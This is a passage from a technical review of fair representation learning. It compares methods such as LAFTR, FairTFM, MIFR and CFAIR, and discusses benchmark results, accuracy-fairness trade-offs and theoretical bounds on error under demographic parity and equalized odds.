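Kenfack and colleagues evaluated FairTFM on 120 tasks from US census surveys, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight states. TabPFNv2.5 is a leading tabular foundation model without a fairness term, and XGBoost is a standard method based on decision trees. The last column gives the larger of the two error rate gaps, whereas LAFTR adds the two.

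| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Larger error rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 0.072 |

At λ = 0.7, FairTFM reduced the demographic parity gap by about a third compared with either baseline. Its accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower than TabPFNv2.5's and 1.5 points lower than XGBoost's. Part of this loss is due to FairTFM's base model, nanoTabPFN, which is deliberately small. On ten tasks, FairTFM at λ = 0.7 had very similar accuracy to nanoTabPFN and consistently smaller gaps.

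They also trained new classifiers, called probes, to predict the sensitive attribute from encoded rows of an Alabama income task. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over sex, race and age, the AUC was 0.783 for the raw features, 0.746 for nanoTabPFN and 0.542 for FairTFM at λ = 25. The AUC for predicting income was 0.834 for the raw features and 0.805 for FairTFM at λ = 0.7. The two FairTFM figures come from different models, so they don't show that one model can hide the attribute almost completely and still keep nearly all the information about income.

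Kenfack and colleagues call the probes linear but say they used XGBoost, which can detect nonlinear patterns and would make the probes a stronger test. However, the probes had little training data. The census tasks have between 3,500 and 12,000 rows, and the probes were trained on 80% of a 20% test split, or at most about 1,900 rows. A user with more data might recover more information.

### Transferring the attribute predictor instead

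In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) address a different case, in which the developer knows the task but doesn't have sensitive attributes for the training texts. They first train a network on other data to predict the attribute, then freeze it. A second network learns the task from the output of a fixed language model. Its loss penalizes statistical dependence between its own hidden layer and that of the attribute predictor. The method therefore transfers to new data the ability to recognize an attribute such as gender, while LAFTR transfers a representation from which the attribute should be hard to recognize.

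The main transfer test uses Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled with 28 occupations. The fairness score is 100 minus the typical difference, in percentage points, between men's and women's true positive rates for an occupation.

| Data used to train the gender predictor | Balanced accuracy on occupations | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fairness penalty) | 82.3% | 85.1 |
| 1% of the Bios training set | 82.4% | 89.0 |
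| 8,640 synthetic sentences | 82.2% | 88.9 |
| 2,700 generated descriptions of people | 82.4% | 88.9 |

The typical difference fell from about 15 points to 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, and the outside data worked as well as the biographies. This was probably an easy case, because gendered words are common in all three sources. When Leteno and colleagues removed such words from the generated descriptions, the gender predictor's accuracy on Bios fell to 75.3% on average and varied widely between runs. An extra training term that aligned the two kinds of text raised this accuracy to 98.0%, and the fairness score on occupations rose from 86.8 to 88.7.

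However, a fresh classifier could still predict gender from the occupation classifier's hidden layer with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.0% without the fairness penalty. The method is therefore closer to Transfer-Fair than to LAFTR. It makes one set of predictions fairer, but its hidden layer would be unsafe to release to users with other tasks. When Leteno and colleagues made the penalty 100 times heavier, the fresh classifier's accuracy fell to 77.7%. But balanced accuracy on occupations also dropped, to 81.2%, and the fairness score fell to 87.9, which means the occupation predictions became slightly less fair.

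## Measured trade-offs between accuracy, reconstruction and fairness

No single setting of LAFTR's weights is best for every owner, so researchers usually compare methods by their Pareto fronts. An encoder is on the Pareto front if no other encoder in the comparison is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on one of them. *Privacy for Fairness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the best representations similarly, in terms of information, as those that cannot become more useful without leaking more about the sensitive attribute, or leak less without becoming less useful.

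Song and colleagues report that on the Adult dataset, LAFTR with the demographic parity adversary had an accuracy of 82.1% and a demographic parity gap of 0.029. Their own method, MIFR, had an accuracy of 82.9% and a gap of 0.037 when they added a classification term. Both are on the Pareto front because MIFR is more accurate and LAFTR has the smaller gap. An encoder with an accuracy of 81.5% and a gap of 0.035 wouldn't be, because LAFTR is better on both measures. A data owner who values one percentage point of accuracy as much as a 0.01 reduction in the gap would be indifferent between LAFTR and MIFR.

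Some trade-offs between accuracy and fairness can be achieved without a fair encoder. Predicting a low income for everyone is right about 75.4% of the time on Adult and has no gap. In the benchmark *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary network without a fairness term reached 85.4% accuracy with a gap of 0.167. Applying that network to a random 17% of people and predicting a low income for the rest gives 77.1% accuracy with a gap of 0.029. At the same gap, LAFTR's accuracy of 82.1% is five percentage points better than this mixture and about three points worse than the ordinary network. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when base rates differ between groups. These comparisons are approximate because the studies prepared the data differently.

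### How the Adult curves were made

For each type of adversary, Madras and colleagues trained encoders without reconstruction at values of γ from 0.1 to 4, and kept the checkpoint of each encoder with the lowest sum of error and gap on validation data. They then trained seven more classifiers on each checkpoint's representations of held-out data, and recorded the classifiers' median accuracy and gap. The curve shows the results on the Pareto front.

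"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" plots results for each of three fairness gaps and compares all three adversaries in each plot. When the gap was small, the adversary designed for that gap tended to give the highest accuracy. This result matters most to an owner who wants a fair encoder, and it supports matching the adversary to the fairness criterion. The advantage was uneven at larger gaps, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

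Their procedure isn't well suited to measuring this instability. All seven classifiers use the same encoder, so taking the median smooths out differences between classifiers but not between encoders. It would take several encoders trained at each γ to see how often, if ever, adversarial training goes wrong.

The rule for choosing a copy may also distort the curves, because it always gives error and gap equal weight. Suppose one copy has an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.12, and another has an error of 0.17 and a gap of 0.09. The second is chosen because its sum is lower, 0.26 against 0.27. But with γ = 0.1, the first would have the lower training loss if the adversary's score equaled the gap. The curves may therefore contain too few points at the high-accuracy end.

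Keeping only the best points also favors encoders that scored well by chance. With 10,000 test records, a demographic parity gap on Adult has a standard error of about 0.009. If ten encoders all had a true gap of 0.05 and independent errors of this size, the lowest measured gap would be about 0.036 on average. Small differences between two fronts are therefore weak evidence that one is better, especially when each point comes from one encoder.

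### Fairness criteria compete with each other

The table shows all three gaps on Adult after Madras and colleagues trained LAFTR to reduce one of them. Song and colleagues reprint these figures and add a row for L-MIFR, the version of their method that adjusts its multipliers automatically.

| Method and training target | Δ_DP | Δ_EO | Δ_EOpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR, demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
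| LAFTR, equalized odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| LAFTR, equal opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| L-MIFR, all three | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.026 |

Each LAFTR encoder has the smallest gap on the fairness measure it was trained for. But the encoder trained for parity has more than three times the equalized odds gap of the one trained for equalized odds, and the one trained for equalized odds has more than four times the parity gap of the one trained for parity.

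This conflict arises because about 31% of men but only 11% of women in Adult are high earners. A classifier that marks 15% of each group as high earners can find every high-earning woman but at most 48% of the high-earning men, so its false negative rates will probably differ widely between the groups. Consistent with this, subtracting the false positive gap in the last column from the equalized odds gap leaves a false negative gap of about 0.22 for the parity encoder and 0.04 for the equalized odds encoder.

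The encoders differ much less on equal opportunity, because low earners rarely get a high-income prediction in either group. Training for this criterion reduced the gap to 0.022, but training for parity gave a gap of 0.027. The difference of 0.005 could easily be noise.

L-MIFR comes second in every column, which makes it attractive to an owner who can't decide between the criteria. However, Song and colleagues don't report L-MIFR's accuracy in this comparison, so the compromise may reduce accuracy without the table showing it. They also used logistic regression as the downstream classifier, while LAFTR's classifier had a hidden layer and could have picked up more complicated patterns.

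### Between all three aims

LAFTR's objective has separate weights for classification, reconstruction and the adversary. The Adult encoders give reconstruction no weight, and the adversary's share of the total weight ranges from 9% to 80%. The one reported Health encoder gives classification no weight and weights reconstruction and the adversary equally. None of these experiments uses all three terms together, as a data owner who has one known task and expects others would want to do.

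Edwards and Storkey trained with all three terms but gave reconstruction little weight, fixing it at 0.05. They drew the adversary's weight at random between 0 and 50 and the classification weight between 0 and 10. They tried 100 settings, also varying the network sizes, and repeated the search on five splits of the data. Their results therefore show a lot about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but little about how much of either is lost when the model must also reconstruct its input.

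They selected models by accuracy minus t times the demographic parity gap, for values of t from 0 to 3. A larger t means accepting a greater loss of accuracy for the same reduction in the gap. On Adult, their method scored higher than Zemel and colleagues' prototype method at every t, and the difference was statistically significant at most of them. It also scored higher at every t on hospital records of about 100,000 diabetes patients, with race as the sensitive attribute and readmission as the label. There the difference was statistically significant up to about t = 2.

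Edwards and Storkey also plotted the gap on Adult against the adversary's share of the combined adversary and classification weights. The gap fell roughly in a straight line as this share rose, then leveled off, with little further gain in fairness. Only about a tenth of their random settings gave the adversary less weight than the classifier, so a finer search at low adversary weights might be more useful than trying higher ones.

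### Reconstruction against removal

*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (Knobbout, 2022) examines the trade-off between reconstructing the input and removing information about the sensitive attribute. Knobbout leaves out classification and compares a new method with Edwards and Storkey's. Neither method gives the decoder the sensitive attribute, so both reward the encoder for keeping it, and LAFTR's trade-off might be milder.

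Knobbout's first change, dampening, adjusts the influence of the adversary according to how much better it does than guessing:

δ = max(0, accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy)

If guessing is right half the time and the adversary is right 75% of the time, δ is 0.5. When δ is near 0, the adversary has little effect on the encoder's training, because an adversary that can't find the attribute is a poor guide to hiding it. When δ is near 1, the adversary almost stops training so that the encoder can catch up. In stacking, the owner then freezes the trained encoder, puts a new one on top and trains that against an adversary too. The new encoder can't recover information that the first one removed.

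One task was to hide which of 60,000 handwritten digits are eights, and the other whether each of 25,000 movie reviews is positive or negative. After training, Knobbout froze each encoder and trained a new neural network to recover the hidden attribute. The table gives this network's accuracy and the spread over ten repetitions.

| Encoder | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.90 | 0.50 |
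| No adversary | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Edwards and Storkey's method, neural network adversary | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.12 |
| Edwards and Storkey's method, logistic regression adversary | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.13 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| Dampening, two stacked encoders | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.02 |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.03 |

According to Knobbout, the new method also reconstructed the data better on both tasks, often almost as well as an encoder trained without an adversary. On the reviews, it also removed more of the protected information, so the older method was not on the Pareto front. The result on the digits is less clear-cut, because a single dampened encoder kept more of the images but also left the eights easier to find. Each extra encoder in the stack improved removal but made reconstruction worse.

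The most worrying figure for LAFTR is probably the spread of 0.12 or 0.13 on the reviews. With the same weights, an owner who trains the older kind of encoder once might get one that hides sentiment well or one that hardly hides it. LAFTR uses a different adversary score, so its spread could be smaller or larger. The comparison also shows that a stronger training adversary doesn't necessarily produce a safer encoder. Logistic regression did slightly better than the neural network, which Knobbout attributes to logistic regression's faster convergence, but the difference is small compared with the spread.

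Song and colleagues measured the same trade-off in units of information. On Adult, they limited information about sex to 0.10 and varied the number of adversary steps per encoder step. Going from one step to ten reduced the representation's information about the record from 10.46 to 9.54 and its information about sex from 0.10 to 0.06. On Heritage Health, where the limit was 0.30, the same change hardly affected information about the record, which went from 16.60 to 16.75, but raised information about age and sex from 0.17 to 0.28.

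Song and colleagues conclude that the number of adversary steps doesn't matter much and that more steps seem to bring the leak closer to the limit. More steps did bring it closer on Heritage Health, but on Adult the leak moved away from the limit. An owner would do better to test several values than to assume that more steps always have the same effect.

### Independent benchmarks

Published results are difficult to compare because small differences in data preparation change them a lot. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported for the Adult dataset in five fairness papers, including LAFTR's, differ by up to 17 percentage points. Their benchmark runs all methods on the same prepared data and comprises 45,079 experiments, which took 14,428 GPU hours.

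One study compared LAFTR with several methods that aim only for fair predictions. Among these, AdvDebias uses an adversary that reads the classifier's output, while another method penalizes the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that needs no adversary. HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity, particularly on tabular data, though it did less well on images. AdvDebias gave scattered results, and changing its weight had no consistent effect. LAFTR's fairness was the most stable during training, which is surprising because researchers often call adversarial training unstable.

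Han and colleagues report LAFTR's trade-offs only as plotted points and give it no overall rank. Unlike the original, their version uses gradient reversal, which they chose for its stability, and much larger networks, with two layers of 256 units. On Adult it trains for 150 steps on batches of 1,024 records, while the learning rate falls to almost zero. Madras and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data. LAFTR may be more stable in the benchmark partly because training stops before the encoder and adversary have had time to oscillate.

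The benchmark measures only the fairness of predictions, so HSIC's good result is relevant to a bank with a single model. A data owner can't infer from it whether a representation trained with HSIC would be safe to release.

Fairness results were noisy even for the ordinary network without a fairness term. Over ten runs on Adult with different seeds and data splits, the standard deviation was 0.3 percentage points for accuracy, 0.7 for the demographic parity gap and 3.1 for the equalized odds gap. Adult contains few high-earning women, so their false negative rate varies a lot. On the small German credit dataset, the parity gap between men and women was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4. Han and colleagues advise against using this dataset to study fairness.

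In the cross-criterion table, the difference between 0.244 and 0.074 in the equalized odds gap is too large to be ordinary noise, but the difference between 0.154 and 0.123 is about one standard deviation and might disappear in another run.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues look for conditions under which such methods fail. They trained about 3,000 models, including some on data with unequal groups or strong correlations between attributes. Their code includes LAFTR and CFAIR. Creager, one of LAFTR's creators, helped them implement LAFTR, so a faulty implementation is less likely. Han and colleagues object that the benchmark covers only adversarial methods and datasets "without fairness implications", such as altered images of digits. The second objection is overstated, because the code also covers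 the Adult dataset.

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a common setup gives a fair comparison. Methods for reducing bias are sensitive to their settings, random seeds and feature selection, so a single setup can favor one algorithm over another. LAFTR's results could depend on its network size, training length and number of adversary steps. A fairer comparison would give each method the same tuning budget, rather than the same settings, and report how its results vary.

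### Choosing the weights in practice

An owner with a known task can start with β = 0, decide how large a gap is acceptable, and then train several encoders at each of perhaps ten values of γ, spaced by factors of about two. Among the values that keep the gap below the limit in nearly all runs, the owner should choose the one with the highest typical accuracy. This is better than minimizing error plus gap, which could accept a gap above the limit in exchange for a small gain in accuracy. The final measurement should use data that wasn't used to choose γ.

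If users will have other tasks, β should be positive. The owner can then vary β/α and γ/α together, and hold back a few labels to check how well the representation supports tasks it wasn't trained for. Five values of each ratio give 25 settings, which means training 125 encoders with five seeds per setting. Training that many is practical for the tiny networks of the LAFTR experiments but not for a large pretrained model.

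The automatic alternative of Song and colleagues, with its fixed limit ε on the leak, updates the multiplier λ (LAFTR's γ/β) after each measurement:

λ ← λ + η · (measured leak − ε)

Here η is a small step size. If the limit is 0.10 and the adversary measures a leak of 0.30, λ goes up by 0.20η and the encoder has to hide more. If the leak falls to 0.05, λ goes down by 0.05η and the encoder can keep more detail. Song and colleagues start λ at 1 and keep it between 0.01 and 100.

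At each of four limits, a single run of the automatic method produced more informative representations within the limit than a grid of 25 fixed settings, with about a twenty-fifth of the computation. A manual search used less computation than the grid. It started each multiplier at 0.1 and doubled it until the encoder met the corresponding limit. With limits for all three fairness criteria, this search took 12 times as much computation as the automatic method, and the result was less informative.

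The limit itself is less intuitive than it looks. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates information to statistical distance, the demographic parity gap satisfies

Δ_DP ≤ √( I(Z; A) / (2 · P(A = 0) · P(A = 1)) )

when I(Z; A) is in nats. For Adult, a limit of 0.1 nats therefore allows a gap of up to 0.48. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, the owner would need a limit of about 0.001. L-MIFR's measured gap of 0.057 was much smaller than its limit of 0.1 required, but that was for one ordinary classifier, not for the worst one a user could train.

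Adjusting the multiplier also makes the encoder more dependent on the adversary. A weak adversary gives the encoder poor guidance even with a fixed γ, but when the multiplier is adjusted to meet a fixed limit, a weak adversary can also lower the multiplier by underestimating the leak. The encoder then gets less pressure to hide the attribute when the adversary is failing to detect it. Song and colleagues prove that the optimization behaves well over all possible probability distributions, but this doesn't extend to neural networks.

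Knobbout's version of the limit is easier to explain to a manager or a regulator. The owner might require that a strong classifier guess gender from the representation with no more than 60% accuracy. Training adds encoders to the stack until an adversary's accuracy falls to that limit or time runs out. The adversary should finish training on the frozen encoder before it is tested, so that the result doesn't depend on an undertrained adversary. For unequal groups, balanced accuracy would be a better measure, since always answering "not an eight" is right for 90% of the digits.

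With any method, training should continue until fairness has settled. Han and colleagues found that the fairness gap fluctuates more than accuracy during training, and that stopping only after the learning rate is very small gives more stable results. Edwards and Storkey suggest skipping the adversary's updates when its accuracy is above about 90%, and skipping the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy is below about 60%. They report that this sometimes helps, and it is simple enough to try before a more complicated method.

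## When accuracy must fall, and when it need not

Better tuning can't remove every loss of accuracy. When base rates differ between groups, a representation that hides group membership must cause some errors, and Zhao and Gordon prove a lower bound on how many.

### The bound and its proof

Let Err₀ and Err₁ be a classifier's error rates in the two groups, Δ_BR the base rate gap of the label, and Δ* the statistical distance between the groups' representations. For every classifier that uses only Z,

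Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ_BR − Δ*

The proof has three steps:

1. Within a group, the rate of positive predictions can differ from the base rate by at most the error rate. If 31 of 100 men are high earners and a classifier marks only 20 men, it must have missed at least 11.
2. One can get from group 0's base rate to group 1's by way of the two rates of positive predictions. The base rate gap is therefore at most Err₀ + Δ_DP + Err₁.
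3. The classifier uses only Z, so its demographic parity gap Δ_DP is at most Δ*. Replacing Δ_DP with Δ* and rearranging gives the bound.

Leaving out the last step gives a bound for a single classifier, Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ_BR − Δ_DP, which holds with or without a fair encoder.

The bad-faith lender has a parity gap of zero and base rates of 0.40 and 0.20, so its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 0.20. They add up to 0.60 because it picks defaulters on purpose. A well-meaning lender with perfect foresight could approve 30 good borrowers in group 0, and 20 good borrowers and 10 defaulters in group 1. Its error rate would be 0.10 in each group, which adds up to the minimum of 0.20.

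In a 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon extend the bound to more than two groups. The minimum then has no simple formula, but a linear program can compute it efficiently.

The base rate gap that matters is the one for the label a user wants to predict, and the data owner may not know which label that is. In the earlier example, loan repayment had a base rate gap of 0.20 but paying rent on time had none. The same representation could therefore force errors in predicting repayment without forcing any in predicting rent payments.

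### The bound on Adult

On Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income. Under exact parity, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.197, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. A classifier with perfect knowledge of everyone's income could reach this minimum in many ways, depending on the share of each group that it marks as high earners:

| Share marked in each group | Men's error | Women's error | Overall error |
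|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| 21.15% | 9.85% | 9.85% | 9.85% |
| 31.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.4% |

The lowest overall error comes from making all the mistakes on women, who make up only a third of the sample. All three overall errors are lower than the 15.7% error of the ordinary network Zhao and Gordon trained. The bound therefore rules out a perfect classifier that satisfies parity, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network has to lose accuracy to satisfy parity.

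How much accuracy is lost to parity in practice depends on how uncertain the predictions are. If a person has a high income with probability p, switching the prediction from high to low adds 2p − 1 errors on average. This is only 0.10 for a man with p = 0.55 but 0.60 for one with p = 0.80. An efficient method switches the most doubtful cases first, so reducing the gap adds few errors at first and more later. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the curve of lowest possible error against the parity gap is convex, which means that each further reduction of the same size adds at least as much error as the one before.

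*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) separates the accuracy loss that no method could avoid from the loss due to a particular method. It estimates the highest possible accuracy at each level of equalized odds and finds that the best existing fairness methods come close to it. Some accuracy loss on real data therefore seems unavoidable, even where Zhao and Gordon's bound doesn't require it. An adversarially trained encoder may not come as close to the highest possible accuracy, though.

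### What Zhao and Gordon measured

Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers on Adult, together with a cross-entropy adversary that read the last hidden layer. The setup had no decoder, so it resembles LAFTR's income experiments more than its transfer experiments. The last column below shows the minimum Err₀ + Err₁ that the bound implies, given the measured parity gap.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Err₀ + Err₁ | Parity gap | Minimum Err₀ + Err₁ |
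|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

A weight of 5 removed about five sixths of the parity gap and increased the error by only 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the gap by another 0.004 and increased the error by a further 3.5 points.

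These results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the theory doesn't explain the pattern. When the adversary's weight rises from 0 (no adversary) to 5, the theory's minimum for the sum of errors rises by 0.157, while the measured sum rises by only 0.020. When the weight rises from 5 to 50, the minimum barely changes, but the measured sum rises by 0.065.

The smaller parity gap at a weight of 50 didn't require the jump in error either. Someone who knows each person's sex could take the predictions of the network trained with a weight of 5 and switch a random 0.4% of women from low to high income. This would also reduce the gap from 0.032 to 0.028, while adding at most 0.13 percentage points to the overall error. The heavier weight may have hidden more information from other possible users, which can't be determined from one classifier's gap. But an owner who sees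 a jump like this should suspect a problem with the training before concluding that the trade-off is unavoidable.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a more encouraging result about the difference between the groups' error rates:

| Err₀ − Err₁ | ≤ n₀ + n₁ + Δ* + D

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lowest error rates that any rule based on Z could reach in each group, and D measures how often the two groups' best rules disagree. If labels are nearly predictable and one rule suits both groups, hiding the group should make the error rates similar. Adult doesn't fit these conditions well. The ordinary network was wrong about roughly 19.5% of men and 8.0% of women. If those rates are near the best possible, n₀ + n₁ alone is about 0.275, and the bound is too loose to be useful. The measured difference between the two groups' error rates was 0.115 without an adversary, 0.106 with an adversary weight of 5, and 0.112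 with a weight of 50.

### Matching groups within each label

LAFTR's equalized odds adversary and CFAIR, the method with one adversary per label, both try to make Z independent of A among people with the same Y. Every classifier based on such a representation has the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) in both groups. Its parity gap is then

Δ_DP = Δ_BR · | TPR − FPR |

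For a perfect classifier, with TPR = 1 and FPR = 0, this equals Δ_BR, so the minimum Err₀ + Err₁ is Δ_BR − Δ_BR = 0.

However, a minimum of zero doesn't guarantee that accuracy stays the same. Suppose two groups are the same size, half of each has Y = 1, and the only available feature is a yes/no test result. The test is right for 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, whatever the person's label. Half of each group tests positive, so releasing the result satisfies demographic parity without lowering accuracy, which is 80% overall. Equalized odds requires equal error rates, so the encoder has to add noise to group 0's results until they are also right only 70% of the time. Overall accuracy then falls to 70% even though the base rates are equal, and nobody in group 1 gets a better prediction.

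Zhao and colleagues want CFAIR to equalize overall error rates as well as the odds. When the odds are equal, the difference between the groups' error rates is Δ_BR · | FPR − FNR |, where FNR is the false negative rate. CFAIR therefore trains its classifier with a loss that gives people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1 the same total weight, to bring FPR and FNR closer together. On Adult, each high earner counts about three times as much as each low earner.

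Equalizing the overall error rate across groups can lower accuracy. On Adult, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.07 and a false negative rate of 0.42 in each group would have an overall error of 15.6%, and the groups' error rates would differ by 6.9 percentage points. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 0.19, the groups would have equal error rates, but the overall error would rise to 19%.

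On Adult, one of two datasets used in the comparison with LAFTR, CFAIR, its variant with an ordinary classification loss, and LAFTR all reached a small equalized odds gap and also reduced the parity gap. Edwards and Storkey's method reduced the parity gap most, as expected from its objective. Every method except CFAIR left a difference of about 0.12 between men's and women's error rates. With an adversary weight of 1,000, CFAIR reduced this difference almost to zero, but the sum of the two error rates rose. Since women have the lower error rate on Adult, their error rate must have risen by about six percentage points or more, and an owner may reasonably not want equality achieved that way.

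The second dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and the sensitive attribute is race. About 47% of the defendants have a positive label, so weighting both labels equally changes little. All the methods lost accuracy as the adversary's weight increased, but CFAIR lost the least and also reduced all three measures of unfairness. CFAIR therefore seems preferable to LAFTR when both labels are about equally common. On data like Adult, the variant with an ordinary classification loss is probably safer.

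### An argument that removal is futile

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly against removing information about A when the aim is accurate prediction. They divide a record into task features, caused by the condition to be predicted, and group features, caused by the sensitive attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is a task feature and the color of the surrounding skin is a group feature. They call data unbiased if group features don't help predict the label once the task features are known.

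The argument goes as follows:

1. A well-trained ordinary network keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest.
2. A representation that is independent of A can depend only on task features.
3. Removal is *effective* if it takes out information about A that an ordinary network would have kept. Such a network keeps group features only if they help to predict the label, so removal can be effective only if the training data are biased.
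4. Removal is *harmless* if, on the test data, the representation contains as much information about the label as the full record does. A representation without group features can achieve this only if the test data are unbiased.
5. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, either both are biased or neither is. Removal therefore can't be both effective and harmless.

This argument covers more cases than Zhao and Gordon's bound. For example, base rates may be equal while a disease looks different in the two groups, or while doctors diagnose it by different standards. But the argument doesn't show how much accuracy falls when the encoder removes information about the protected attribute.

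Jones and colleagues discuss one way the argument can fail. A network with too little training data may rely on group features that don't help, and removing them could improve its predictions. They doubt this matters much for large networks and datasets. It could matter more for a user who trains a classifier on a few hundred records.

A more serious problem is the claim that a representation independent of A can depend only on task features. A counterexample is the four clusters from the second section, where the label depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, x₁ is the task feature, x₂ is the group feature, and the same condition looks different in the two groups. The encoder that flips every point with a negative x₂ depends on x₂, yet it hides the group and allows perfect prediction of the label. An ordinary network could easily keep both coordinates,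 which would reveal the group. In that case, the flip removes the group information without lowering accuracy on data from the same distribution.

The proof does not account for encoders that combine a group feature with other features in a way that hides the group. The corrected condition depends on s(X), the best possible estimate of the probability that Y = 1 given the record X. If Z retains all the information in X about Y, anyone can compute s(X) from Z, so if Z is independent of A, s(X) must be too. Conversely, if s(X) is independent of A, the owner can release s(X) without losing any information about Y. An encoder can therefore remove all information about A without losing any about Y exactly when s(X) has the same distribution in both groups.

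Few real datasets are likely to meet this condition. The ordinary network had a parity gap of 0.189 on Adult, which suggests that the best scores for men and women also differ considerably. Jones and colleagues' practical conclusion therefore probably holds for most single tasks, despite the gap in their proof. But even when the best score for one task is already fair, a data owner may still have reason to remove information about A, because users with other tasks could misuse the information that an ordinary encoder keeps.

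### Training on biased data and testing on clean data

The argument doesn't establish whether removal helps when the training data are biased and the test data aren't. Jones and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. They used five datasets to form eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, each with a yes/no diagnosis to predict. Across 660 training runs, they compared an ordinary network with an adversarial method and with Zhao and colleagues' method of matching groups within each label.

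When the training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it, in both groups and all eleven combinations. They then introduced three kinds of bias into the training data for group 1 and tested on unaltered data. Each affected half of the group's patients with a positive diagnosis:

| Change to the training data | Effect of adversarial removal on accuracy |
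|---|---|
| Blur their images | Helped group 1 where groups were easy to tell apart |
| Drop them from the data | Little or no benefit |
| Relabel them as healthy | Little or no benefit |

Across all three kinds of bias, removing group information worked better when a network could more easily tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, list the AUC of networks trained to predict the group, which ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal images to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. When this AUC was high, removal helped group 1 and left accuracy in group 0 about the same, but when it was low, removal substantially reduced accuracy in both groups. The method that matches groups within each label showed the same trends.

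One reason is that a network can't treat groups differently if it can't tell them apart. For an image x,

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x, A = 0) · P(A = 0 | x) + P(Y = 1 | x, A = 1) · P(A = 1 | x)

The network can learn a separate rule for each group, including any bias in the labels, if x reveals the group, but it learns an average of the two rules if x contains no information about the group. In another experiment, Jones and Glocker relabeled 25% of group 1's positive patients as healthy. Ordinary networks had no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for predicting the group from x was below 0.9. Above that, the loss for group 1 tended to grow with the AUC. So when groups are hard to tell apart, biased labels do little harm that removing group information could undo, and the adversary may push the encoder to discard useful medical details.

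The same formula may explain why removal helped mislabeled patients so little. Suppose the two groups are equally common among patients with a certain kind of image, and 60% of these patients in each group have the disease. A network predicts disease when its learned probability is above 50%.

| Group 1's positives relabeled | Learned for group 0 | Learned for group 1 | Learned for both after removal |
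|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% |

Removing information about the group leaves the labels biased and spreads their bias over everyone. This helps only if the bias is small enough for the average to stay on the right side of the cutoff. With 25% relabeled, removal corrects the predictions for group 1, but with 50%, as in the experiment, it makes the predictions for group 0 wrong too.

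These results come from artificial changes to images and may not carry over to tabular datasets like Adult. Jones and colleagues also used the same training weights throughout, chosen so that the adversary did no better than always guessing the larger group. A milder adversary might have reduced accuracy less. They acknowledge that realistic tests are difficult, since anyone who had unbiased data to test on could train on it instead.

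### Parity for its own sake, and biased labels

The case against removal assumes that the aim is to predict the recorded label as accurately as possible. Jones and colleagues distinguish this from the aim of equalizing decisions between groups, for which Zemel and colleagues developed fair representations. They don't argue that either aim is wrong. A company that sells data to credit card advertisers may accept less accurate targeting to prevent steering. Removal would then be "harmful" by Jones and colleagues' definition but still achieve its purpose. Lower accuracy is much harder to defend in medical diagnosis, where equal treatment could mean that more patients in both groups are misdiagnosed.

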